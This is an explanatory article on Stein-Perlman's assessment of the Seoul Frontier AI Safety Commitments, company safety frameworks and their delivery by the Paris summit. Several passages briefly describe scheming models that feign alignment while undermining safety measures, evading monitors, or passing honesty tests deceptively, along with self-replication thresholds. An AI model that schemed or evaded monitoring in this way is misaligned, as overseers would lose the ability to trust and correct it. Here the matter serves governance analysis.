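# Zach Stein-Perlman's analysis of the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

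## What did the companies promise in Seoul, and who was checking?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge by companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced it, with sixteen signatories, on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Before the next summit in France, each company promised to publish a plan for handling the most severe risks from its AI models, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. On the day of the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, went through the text paragraph by paragraph and noted which companies were already following it. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a one-person website that graded AI companies on safety.

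### The summit and the signatories

The Seoul summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety. The UK had hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 governments signed a non-binding declaration on cooperating over AI risks. On 21 May 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a virtual session for world leaders, and ministers met the next day. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the Australian government lists three documents that the governments produced: the declaration, its annex and a ministerial statement. The company pledge is separate, and only the companies take on obligations under it.

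Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu.ai (China). Stored copies of Stein-Perlman's post list only fifteen names because they mistakenly omit Google. Google appears in the text of the pledge and in the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which lists it as "Google / Google DeepMind" (Google DeepMind is its AI laboratory).

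Four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, when the UK government added them to its web page for the commitments. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. The deadline was the French summit, which opened the following Monday, so the new signatories were added three days before it, while the first sixteen had known about it for almost nine months.

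### What a safety framework is

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, which states in advance how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first such policy followed that September. It was the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Stein-Perlman uses "RSP" for every company's framework.

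Biological weapons give the simplest example of how one works. The first version of the RSP (Anthropic, 2023), in effect from 19 September 2023, sorts models into "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. At level 2, where Anthropic placed its own models at the time, a model may offer some information about bioweapons, but not reliably enough to be of practical use. A model crosses the threshold to level 3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what is already possible with search engines and textbooks. During training, Anthropic runs dangerous-capability evaluations to check for warning signs that the model is nearing level 3. A high score is a sign of danger, and the policy then prescribes a response. Anthropic must protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model,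 which anyone who steals them can run) well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers are unlikely to get them. It must also hold back release until expert red-teamers, who attack a model to bring out its worst behaviour, have found no risk of catastrophe. If these measures are not ready in time, Anthropic commits to pause.

A threshold can be a number or a description. Anthropic's threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. For bioweapons, the company had only the description above and was still working out the tests with outside specialists.

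Two other signatories already had frameworks when the pledge came out. The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, adopted in 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those at high or below. A forum summary titled *OpenAI preparedness framework* lists the initial risk categories as cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled.

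Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the pledge. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, describe the same sequence. Researchers identify the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm, run "early warning evaluations" often enough to notice before a model reaches them, and apply a mitigation plan when a model triggers a warning. A mitigation, here and in the pledge, is any measure that lowers the risk, such as blocking misuse or guarding the weights. The mitigation plan was meant to take into account "the overall balance of benefits and risks", which leaves more room for discretion than Anthropic's promise to pause. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

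These three companies had at least begun what they pledged to do. According to Stein-Perlman, the other thirteen original signatories had no such thresholds or planned mitigations, though Meta was already doing some testing for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### The text of the pledge

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) opens with the companies' promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly. Each company also promises to show how it has done so by publishing a safety framework for severe risks in time for the summit in France. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three outcomes.

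| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and manage risks | I | Assess the risks of its models across their life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. Consider how well its mitigations work and, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluations. |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, with input from trusted actors. Explain the choice, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to a threshold. |
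| | III | Describe how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights. |
| | IV | Set out the process it will follow if a model's risks reach a threshold. In the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model. |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out paragraphs I to IV, and take account of emerging science and standards. |
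| 2. Be accountable | VI | Adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources. |
| 3. Be transparent | VII | Tell the public how it is implementing paragraphs I to VI, with exceptions. Share further detail with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks, the adequacy of its framework and its adherence to that framework. |

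Paragraph IV contains the strongest promise. If mitigations cannot keep risks below the thresholds, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Sunak's government put this near the top of its press release, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist then leading an international scientific report on AI safety, specifically welcomed it. Under paragraph II, each company sets its own thresholds, so how much the promise binds a company depends on where it sets them. The company also judges whether a model has reached a threshold, and may go ahead only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below it. A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

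Another sentence near the start states that the companies' approaches to all three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and that a company that changes its approach will publish an update with its reasons. The sentence covers all of paragraphs I to VIII, so on its face a company may revise even the way it carries out paragraph IV.

The transparency promise also has limits. Under paragraph VII, a company may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. A company that involves no outsiders in its risk assessments can satisfy paragraph VIII by disclosing that.

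The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Read literally, this definition means that a signatory whose models trail well behind the leaders has no frontier model for its framework to cover, but it has still promised to publish a framework by the deadline.

The companies also affirmed a list of current good practices. These include internal and external red-teaming, protection of model weights, rewards for people who report flaws, and ways for users to tell whether a picture or recording is AI-generated. The deadline applied only to the safety framework, not to these practices.

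The pledge therefore requires a company to do three separate things: publish a framework on time, include in it what paragraphs II to IV call for, and follow it, as paragraph VI requires. Readers can check the first by looking at the company's website and the second by reading the framework closely. The third is harder to check because it often depends on tests and decisions inside the company, and outsiders see only what the company chooses to release.

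### No enforcement body

Nobody was responsible for enforcing the commitments. The text calls them voluntary and sets up no regulator, auditor or complaints procedure, and no penalty for a company that misses the deadline. It mentions home governments as possible sources of advice on thresholds and possible recipients of confidential details, mostly qualified by "as appropriate". Bengio welcomed the pledge but said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would "obviously have to" accompany it. According to its *AI Seoul Summit* report, Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

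Four major developers had reportedly agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to do so. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, suspecting that the companies had never made such a commitment. Six months after the summit, informed observers could not agree on what the companies had promised there. The Seoul pledge was at least a dated, public text with numbered paragraphs, so anyone could compare a company's published framework with it.

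### AI Lab Watch

There was no official checker, so checking was left to whoever chose to do it. METR keeps a public index of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR notes that listing a document does not endorse its substance, while Stein-Perlman was more willing to pass judgement.

AI Lab Watch was three weeks old when the companies signed. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced the project on 30 April 2024, describing it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and as the work of one person, though a friend had done most of the web development. Stein-Perlman listed actions that AI companies should take to reduce extreme risks, then scored the companies against the list. The site was originally meant to attract attention, but by the launch Stein-Perlman had concluded that it wouldn't, and published it largely to get feedback on whether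 to continue.

The scores rest on public information, so a company that takes good precautions but doesn't disclose them gets little credit. One commenter at the launch objected that Google protects its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but had found no objective criterion, based on public information, that would capture it.

The site was still running more than a year later, and as of July 2025 AI Lab Watch (2025) covered seven companies: six Seoul signatories and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Risk assessment carried 27% of the total weight, followed by preparation for scheming at 21%. Scheming is when a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working to undermine their safety measures. Anthropic scored highest with 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%, and no other company scored above 5%. Stein-Perlman,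 who writes on the home page of worrying that future AI could cause an existential catastrophe, called the weights and individual scores "largely judgment calls" and endorsed the words on the site more than the numbers.

None of these percentages measures compliance with the Seoul commitments. The site tracked companies' promises on a separate page, which has no connection to the scorecard, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments*. The analysis of 21 May 2024 was even more informal. It has no scores, and Stein-Perlman said he wrote its comments on each company "off the top of my head" from public information. He invited readers to correct them.

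## How strong did Stein-Perlman think the pledge was?

Stein-Perlman thought the pledge was nearly the best promise the governments could have obtained, but he doubted that anyone would hold the companies to it. In his post of 21 May 2024, he wrote that part of him found it "amazing", second only to getting all the companies to adopt one specific policy. But as far as he could tell, people paid almost no attention to the contents of the existing frameworks or whether companies followed them, and gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google credit just for having safety plans. If that continued, a new signatory could earn the same credit by publishing almost anything.

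He also called the pledge "more real" than almost any other kind of commitment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which signed the Seoul pledge, had already signed voluntary safeguards brokered by the White House in 2023. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek grouped the Seoul pledge with these earlier "lofty-sounding but non-binding" commitments. The Seoul pledge added a duty for each company to write down in advance the point at which it would stop.

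Stein-Perlman summarized the pledge as a commitment to make responsible scaling policies (RSPs), and commenters argued about what that meant. One thought a real RSP must limit creating a model as well as releasing it, and must set red lines in advance. In this commenter's view, the company must also give outsiders evidence that it is keeping its word, and before crossing a red line whose safeguards it has not yet worked out, it must publish a new policy and let the public examine it. Another commenter replied that no existing policy met this standard. Paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul text cover the limits and the red lines. But the text provides for no period of public scrutiny, and its transparency promise has exceptions, so a company could keep the whole pledge without having an RSP in the first commenter's sense.

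### Who was already complying

Stein-Perlman's informal notes on compliance cover six of the eight paragraphs. "Level 3" and "level 4" in the table are Anthropic's AI Safety Levels.

| Paragraph | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Other signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Good tests for dangerous capabilities; commits to regular testing | Probably good tests, but no published details; commits to regular testing | Good tests; only "aims" for regular testing | Meta: some testing, but insufficient. Others: none |
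| II. Thresholds | General thresholds; has largely turned level 3 into concrete tests | General thresholds, without concrete tests | General thresholds, without concrete tests | Nothing |
| III. Mitigations | Commits to mitigations before level 3, but they are neither concrete nor great | Commits to reduce risk to acceptable levels, by unclear means | No direct commitment; will make a plan after warning signs | Nothing |
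| IV. Process at a threshold | Applies measures named in advance, or pauses until it has | Applies measures not named in advance, or pauses as a "last resort" | Commits to make a plan | Nothing |
| VII. Transparency | Commits to publish methods and results "where possible"; says it shares findings with government and other labs | "Clearly failing": no test results or scorecard for GPT-4o | No separate note | No separate note |
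| VIII. Explaining outside involvement | No explicit explanation; outside audits should verify mitigations at level 4 | No explicit explanation; promised scorecard still missing | No explicit explanation; has published some results and is "exploring" outside evaluation | No explicit explanation |

Stein-Perlman left out paragraphs V and VI as "too meta to evaluate". An outsider has few benchmarks for judging a promise to keep investing (V) or to follow through (VI). But leaving out VI meant that the notes mostly record what companies had written down, not whether they acted on it. Paragraph VII was also hard to evaluate because he was working from public information and could not tell what companies were sharing privately with governments or each other.

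No company did well on outside testing. Google gave the UK's AI Safety Institute access to Gemini before release, but only to a version with harmlessness training and safety filters. Testing such a version reveals much more about its refusals than about its underlying abilities, which an attacker might reach by getting round the refusals. Stein-Perlman didn't count hiring external red-teamers as outside evaluation either, because evaluators need to be expert at elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. One commenter thought that even Google's and Anthropic's own tests, which Stein-Perlman rated as good, "could be massively improved". The commenter wrote that elicitation had no established science and that the test suites contained very few different tasks.

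Some entries also fit poorly with what Stein-Perlman had published three days earlier, in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024). He wrote there that Google DeepMind's framework contained no commitments and never used the word "commit". It described an aim to run tests every time effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning, but did not tie any safeguard to a test result. "Commits to make a plan" is thus a generous reading. He also noted that Microsoft claimed to have worked with OpenAI to define capability thresholds that would trigger a review by a joint safety board before a release. Microsoft had given no details, and Stein-Perlman suspected that the reviews might not concern dangerous capabilities. Still, "nothing" is slightly too harsh for Microsoft under paragraph II. Neither correction changes the main pattern,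 in which three companies had frameworks and thirteen did not.

### The GPT-4o scorecard

The post's sharpest criticism is of OpenAI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) promised a frequently updated scorecard showing the level of risk in each category, before and after mitigations. In December 2023, Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI preparedness framework* that the scorecard did not yet exist. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul announcement. The company said it had evaluated the model under the framework and found medium risk or below, but it published neither the tests nor a rating for each category. Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI was taking credit for complying with a framework it was not following. The omission was a bad sign for how OpenAI would treat paragraph VII, though it did not breach the pledge, which OpenAI had not yet signed.

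In late July OpenAI added a scorecard to its GPT-4o page, giving only an overall rating of medium. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) gave the breakdown by category on 8 August, 87 days after the model's release. OpenAI rated the model low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium for persuasion. The overall rating was medium because the framework uses the highest category rating.

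The card also described the tests. Given ten attempts at each of 172 hacking-competition tasks, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. In 100 trials, it never completed a full self-replication task without help. On political topics, articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o were no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons.

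In *GPT-4o system card* (2024), Stein-Perlman wrote "At last" and congratulated OpenAI on publishing the card, but he found it unclear whether better prompting and tools would have improved the model's results on persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI had also tested how well people answered questions about making a biological threat with either the internet or GPT-4o. Stein-Perlman read its graph as showing a clear boost from the model, which the text of the card did not mention. OpenAI defines low risk as help comparable to search engines and textbooks, so a clear boost would be hard to reconcile with a low rating. However, a medium rating requires "meaningfully improved assistance" that makes experts better able to create a threat, and higher scores on written questions may not amount to that.

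Outside testing also came late. The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their results could not affect the decision to release it. OpenAI has since renamed the scorecard "Capabilities Reports", and in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) it committed to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model.

### What the pledge left open

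A company can fill in every row of the table above and still have a bad framework. Stein-Perlman pointed out that his notes did not cover where a company sets its thresholds or whether its mitigations are sufficient. He considered both "absolutely crucial", and the pledge leaves them to the companies.

The companies' thresholds for biological weapons show how much room paragraph II gives them. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that gives existing experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat counts as medium risk, and OpenAI may release it. The same model could cross Anthropic's level 3 threshold and trigger extra safeguards there but none at OpenAI, and both companies would still be following paragraph II. OpenAI's highest risk level, critical, includes, for example, a model that can conduct AI research entirely by itself.

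Stein-Perlman considered OpenAI's thresholds far too high and Anthropic's level 3 reasonable. A commenter on his DeepMind post agreed about OpenAI's thresholds but found the comparison unfair, because OpenAI had at least tried to describe the most dangerous models, while Anthropic had put off its commitments for level 4 and so left nothing to criticise. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic at least knew about the gap and admitted it. Two close readers of the same documents, both worried about the same risks, could not agree on which was better, which suggests why governments would have struggled to write thresholds into the pledge. Stein-Perlman conceded that it is hard to set commitments about thresholds and mitigations. He also argued that nobody can call a threshold too high without knowing which safeguards go with it.

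Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds. However, according to TechRepublic, 27 countries and the European Union agreed in a separate statement at the summit to develop shared risk thresholds with companies and researchers, and to discuss them in Paris. China took part in the summit but did not sign that statement.

Stein-Perlman had a narrower complaint about paragraph VIII. He stressed that explaining whether outsiders are involved is different from involving them. He is right, but an explanation has some value. Because OpenAI disclosed when METR and Apollo had tested GPT-4o, Stein-Perlman could object that the tests should have come before the release.

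He was also doubtful about the signatories. He wrote that good frameworks "probably require the right spirit" and that most of the companies employed nobody working on dangerous-capability evaluations or on scalable alignment (keeping models to their developers' intentions as they become more capable). He gave no staff numbers, and the companies had almost nine months to hire people or bring in outside help. But some of their statements in the UK government's press release support his doubts. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, welcomed the growing focus on "the most pressing concerns" and named misinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. A framework about those problems would miss the catastrophic misuse that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had built their frameworks around.

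Stein-Perlman feared that if a company produced a basically meaningless framework, people might not notice. The early coverage gave this fear some support. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank, discusses the new network of government safety institutes as a major outcome of the summit but doesn't mention the company pledge. One of Stein-Perlman's readers suggested that the companies' plans get little scrutiny because many people able to criticise them want to stay on good terms with the companies. The scorecard affair, however, suggests that people might notice. One person with a website compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework and complained repeatedly, and OpenAI eventually published what it had promised, though it is unknown whether the complaints had any effect.

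Finally, Stein-Perlman criticized the pledge for not mentioning scheming, alignment or control (measures that keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to). It also contains nothing specific on internal deployment, although he thought a lot of the risk might come from companies using their own models to develop AI. Safeguards that start at public release would not cover months of earlier use inside the company.

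The wording leaves some room to cover internal use, since paragraph I applies across a model's life cycle and paragraph IV restricts development as well as deployment. But the ambiguity mattered in practice. Replying to Stein-Perlman's post on the company's framework, a senior member of Google DeepMind's staff explained that "deployment" there meant external deployment unless otherwise stated, and that its deployment safeguards were aimed only at misuse. The company had started with misuse because it seemed likely to appear first. That is a defensible order of work for one company in 2024, but a weaker reason for leaving misaligned models out of a pledge that signatories were meant to keep applying as models improved. Anthropic's policy already treated internal and external deployment alike, so the governments had an example to follow.

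### The case for the pledge

Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, called the commitments "a crucial and historic step forward for international AI governance". Stein-Perlman quoted this with "maybe" before it. Garfinkel expected the pledge to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough, but Stein-Perlman doubted that the public would make that judgment. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, valued the agreement on "red lines", the points beyond which development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards.

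Stein-Perlman gave the pledge most credit for its international reach. He was pleased that Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and a Chinese company had joined. One of his readers found that three Chinese developers, 01.AI, Alibaba and Zhipu, had models in the top 20 of a popular chatbot ranking. Of these, only Zhipu had signed. 01.AI joined later, but Alibaba and Baidu were still not among the twenty signatories in February 2025. The pledge may have had some influence beyond its signatories, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute wrote in April 2025 that China's own AI Safety Commitments reflected it.

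Several supporters saw the pledge as a first step towards law. Bengio expected regulation to accompany it, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post illustrated how that might work with water companies that sign a voluntary compact to assess the risk of sewage spills. The compact may reduce spills only a little, but a year later the government can require the companies to publish the assessments, and they will find it awkward to back out.

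Another commenter doubted that such frameworks were a sound basis for law. The frameworks rest on the assumptions that development should continue until tests reveal a danger and that there will then be time to build safeguards. Lawmakers starting from scratch might instead require a company to show that a model is safe before going ahead. Writing the frameworks into law could make the weaker rule hard to replace.

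Critics outside the field mostly objected that companies were setting their own limits. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wanted regulation with "teeth" and institutions that set limits on behalf of the people affected. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* (2024), published nine days after the pledge, accepted that frameworks were useful as one layer of defence, but said that companies could violate them without serious repercussions and that profit motives would push them to do so. The newsletter called for binding law and suggested placing legal duties on chip designers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers.

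A reader of the newsletter who had studied voluntary commitments in other industries thought this assessment undersold such commitments. A company that drops a public promise looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators, and may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to sell a product. If it is publicly traded, it may also be liable for misleading shareholders. Teams and procedures are also hard to get rid of once they exist. These pressures are real, but in 2024 the liability to stock-market investors did not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, which were all privately held. The damage to a company's reputation also depends on somebody noticing the breach, and Stein-Perlman mainly worried that nobody would.

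## Did the companies deliver by the February 2025 deadline?

Only about half of the signatories had published a safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Writing that week, Stein-Perlman called the new frameworks "all vague and weak" and frameworks in general "mostly toothless, unfortunately". He had feared in May 2024 that empty frameworks might go unnoticed, but both he and the Midas Project, a watchdog group that graded all sixteen original signatories, read them closely.

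### The months before the deadline

In May 2024 Stein-Perlman announced AI Lab Watch's page of company promises, though he gave his verdict on the Seoul deadline elsewhere. He argued in the announcement that companies should often tie their promises to warning signs, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some measures are expensive and achieve little if only one company takes them. For those, he wanted a company to promise to act once it was assured that the other leading developers would too, and to explain how those developers could give that assurance.

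Safety frameworks consist largely of promises to act if warning signs appear. In *The current state of RSPs* (2024), published three months before the deadline, Stein-Perlman explained that this approach is appealing because people who disagree about when the signs will appear may still agree on what a company should do about them. But it is hard to design good tests for dangerous abilities in advance, and to know which safeguards would be enough.

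Stein-Perlman illustrated the problem with the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic of catastrophic AI risk. A framework passes if another company could copy it, put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense, and still behave safely, or at least fail visibly to everyone. Stein-Perlman said nobody knew how to write a framework that would pass unless it was extremely conservative.

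Anthropic's policy shows why. By then, a model crossed Anthropic's threshold for biological and similar weapons if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic science background, compared with online resources from 2023. A sceptic could decide that even a great deal of help was not significant. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research was numerical. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which counts both computing power and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A model would cross the threshold if it produced two years of that growth in one year, a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35). Somebody at the company still has to project whether a model would do this. Stein-Perlman called the thresholds imprecise and the safeguards abstract. Anthropic had not yet written the rules for level 4, which he thought would matter much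 more than level 3.

Stein-Perlman was more critical of OpenAI. He thought its promise to release only models with medium risk or below after mitigations was barely more specific than a promise to release only safe models. OpenAI did not explain, for example, how robust a model's refusals had to be. It also seemed to be legally required to share its models with Microsoft, which OpenAI's framework did not bind.

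Stein-Perlman found no strong outside checks that might have made up for some of this vagueness. Outside evaluators mostly lacked the access to test models well, and they had no advance permission to publish their findings. In December 2023, OpenAI had promised independent audits of its scorecard, but he saw no sign of them eleven months later. Anthropic had recently promised to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year.

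In early February 2025, Google DeepMind partly fixed its framework's failure to connect dangers to safeguards by recommending a security level for some of the dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman thought these levels were low. He liked the new material on models that deceive their developers, but found the document "not very commitment-y". Google also warned that it might adopt the protocols only if other companies adopted similar ones. One reader asked sarcastically whether the Seoul text let companies abandon their promises when others were doing worse. The text has no such clause, but it lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

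### The verdict

Many more frameworks came out in the last week before the summit, as Stein-Perlman had expected. He divided a framework into four parts: thresholds beyond which a model might be dangerous by default, a plan for testing whether a model has reached them, a planned response if it has, and measures that hold the company to account. A "maximally lazy" framework has vague or extremely high thresholds, poor or unspecified tests, a promise to make the model safe instead of real safeguards, and no accountability measures. He thought such a framework would be little better than a bare promise to deploy AI safely, and that the new frameworks were "basically like that".

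The table gives his notes on four of them, with the xAI entry as he first wrote it.

| Company | Thresholds | Evaluation | Response | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No separate note | Promises "state-of-the-art methods" but names no tests | "Further review and mitigations required"; takes security seriously but gives few specifics | Not really any |
| Meta | High and vague | Vague | Vague, but suggests it would not release the weights of a dangerous model | None |
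| Amazon | High and vague | Vague | Vague, with a useful list of current security practices | Not really any |
| xAI (draft) | Would be test results, but do not exist yet | Cheap tests, such as multiple-choice questions | Examples of safeguards, but no way to tell if they work; nothing for misaligned models | No separate note |

Microsoft described its thresholds in some detail. In the extracts that METR collected, a model is high-risk if it gives meaningful help to a doctoral-level expert developing a new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, or to someone with an ordinary science education developing a known one. But Microsoft did not specify which tests would show this. Amazon similarly promised "Safety Measures" designed to stop users from drawing out a model's dangerous abilities, but did not explain how they would work. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all said nothing about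 alignment or internal deployment, which Stein-Perlman had also found missing from the pledge.

Meta's framework makes the most dramatic promise of the four, but it has a loophole. Meta will "stop development" of a model that reaches its critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated". A model reaches that threshold if it would "uniquely enable" any listed scenario that could end in catastrophe. In one, a small group with low or moderate skills succeeds at the complex laboratory work behind a known biological weapon.

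If Meta's testers find that a model helps with this work, the company first has to decide whether the model *uniquely* enables the scenario, and it could argue that a rival's model already offers the same help. It then has to decide whether any mitigation would reduce the risk, but it hasn't specified how it would determine this. Development stops only if Meta concludes that the model does uniquely enable the scenario and that no mitigation would reduce the risk, and its framework gives no outsider the power to overrule it. Even for its most dangerous models, Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

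Part of this loophole comes from paragraph IV of the Seoul text, which also lets each company judge its own mitigations. Meta added the word "uniquely" and the commercial exception.

Stein-Perlman gave Meta credit for its position on model weights. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, and the company can't take the model back. Meta, which had built its reputation in AI on publishing weights, now suggested that it would keep a dangerous model's weights private, and that any version it offered through its own servers would be fairly hard to trick into misbehaving. He saw loopholes here too, but Meta had not stated the principle before. A commenter welcomed the public statement because it might help turn such standards into law, but thought the "commercially practicable" exception kept it from being a commitment.

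### The partial retraction about xAI

xAI published its document on the day the summit opened and called it a draft for "future models not currently in development". A commenter objected to Stein-Perlman's verdict, pointing out that xAI's thresholds were "entirely concrete and not extremely high" and that its draft did not belong in the same bucket as Meta's framework. Stein-Perlman replied that the commenter was mostly right about the tests and thresholds, and apologised for his sloppiness. For misuse, xAI had given example benchmarks with example scores, and the scores seemed to him "very reasonably low".

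Stein-Perlman maintained his objection to the safeguards. Most frameworks require more protection once a model reaches a threshold, but xAI's draft requires the model to score below the threshold with its protections switched on. A model trained to refuse can score low even if a skilled attacker could still get harmful help from it. He wanted a capable red team to attack the protected model. The safeguards would pass if the team failed, or if breaking them took so much effort that the model no longer made the harm easier to cause.

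He also doubted xAI's two benchmarks for loss of control. One had been published that same day, and the other was still unpublished. He admitted that he had spent about three minutes on the question, but he was doubtful in general because a model that is deceiving its developers may behave well on a test of its honesty. xAI promised an updated framework within three months but missed the deadline. When the final version appeared, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* found that it reduced risk very little.

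The retraction weakens the claim that all the new frameworks were vague. xAI had been more exact about thresholds than companies with far more safety staff. But its numbers were only examples, and xAI did not apply them to any model it was building at the time.

### What a strong framework would contain

Stein-Perlman would also have liked to see tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and scheming. The tests would be hard enough to be informative, and testers would try seriously to elicit the model's full capabilities. Thresholds would be low enough to trigger the response before a model could enable a catastrophe. Ideally, they would be expressed as test results, though he conceded that this is "genuinely hard".

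For misuse, the company would explain how it will judge its safeguards, for instance with a red-team exercise like the one he wanted from xAI. For scheming, it would have a second AI system watch the model's actions, replace suspicious ones and send the worst to human reviewers. It would then test whether this monitoring works against a model trying to evade it.

He based his security proposals on the view that no company can protect its weights from determined, sophisticated attackers. He wanted companies to admit this publicly, call the risk unacceptable, and avoid building models that are more dangerous than any existing model that is equally easy to steal. He also wanted each company to promise to adopt very strong, costly security if all other developers were willing to do the same, a kind of conditional promise he had recommended in May 2024.

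To be accountable, a company would publish enough about its tests for others to judge them. It would also have an external auditor review its work and say publicly whether the tests and framework were adequate and whether the company had good reasons for keeping some details secret.

No company came close to all of this, but the older frameworks had some of it. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's framework "fine", except that it stopped at level 3, had little accountability and did not address how to control a scheming model. He gave some credit to Google DeepMind for its work on scheming and monitoring, and to Anthropic and OpenAI for committing to run tests.

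The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, was more critical. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* covers five frameworks, including Meta's framework and xAI's draft. MIRI argues that they fall short of the basic risk assessment expected in mature industries, where the worst possible accident is far less serious than extinction and the system being inspected cannot sabotage the inspection. By that standard, filling the gaps on Stein-Perlman's list might not be enough.

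### How many companies published?

Counts of compliance differ depending on their date and which signatories they include. Stein-Perlman's "half" dates from the week of the summit. He complained that Nvidia, which joined late, had published nothing, so his count included late signatories. By December 2025, METR listed published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories, including Nvidia. If the other eleven frameworks were all out in time for the summit, "half" meant eleven of twenty. In that case, ten of the original sixteen signatories had a framework, because the eleventh was from Magic, which also joined late.

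Eight signatories had no frontier safety policy in December 2025. METR recorded nothing from six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but included no plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

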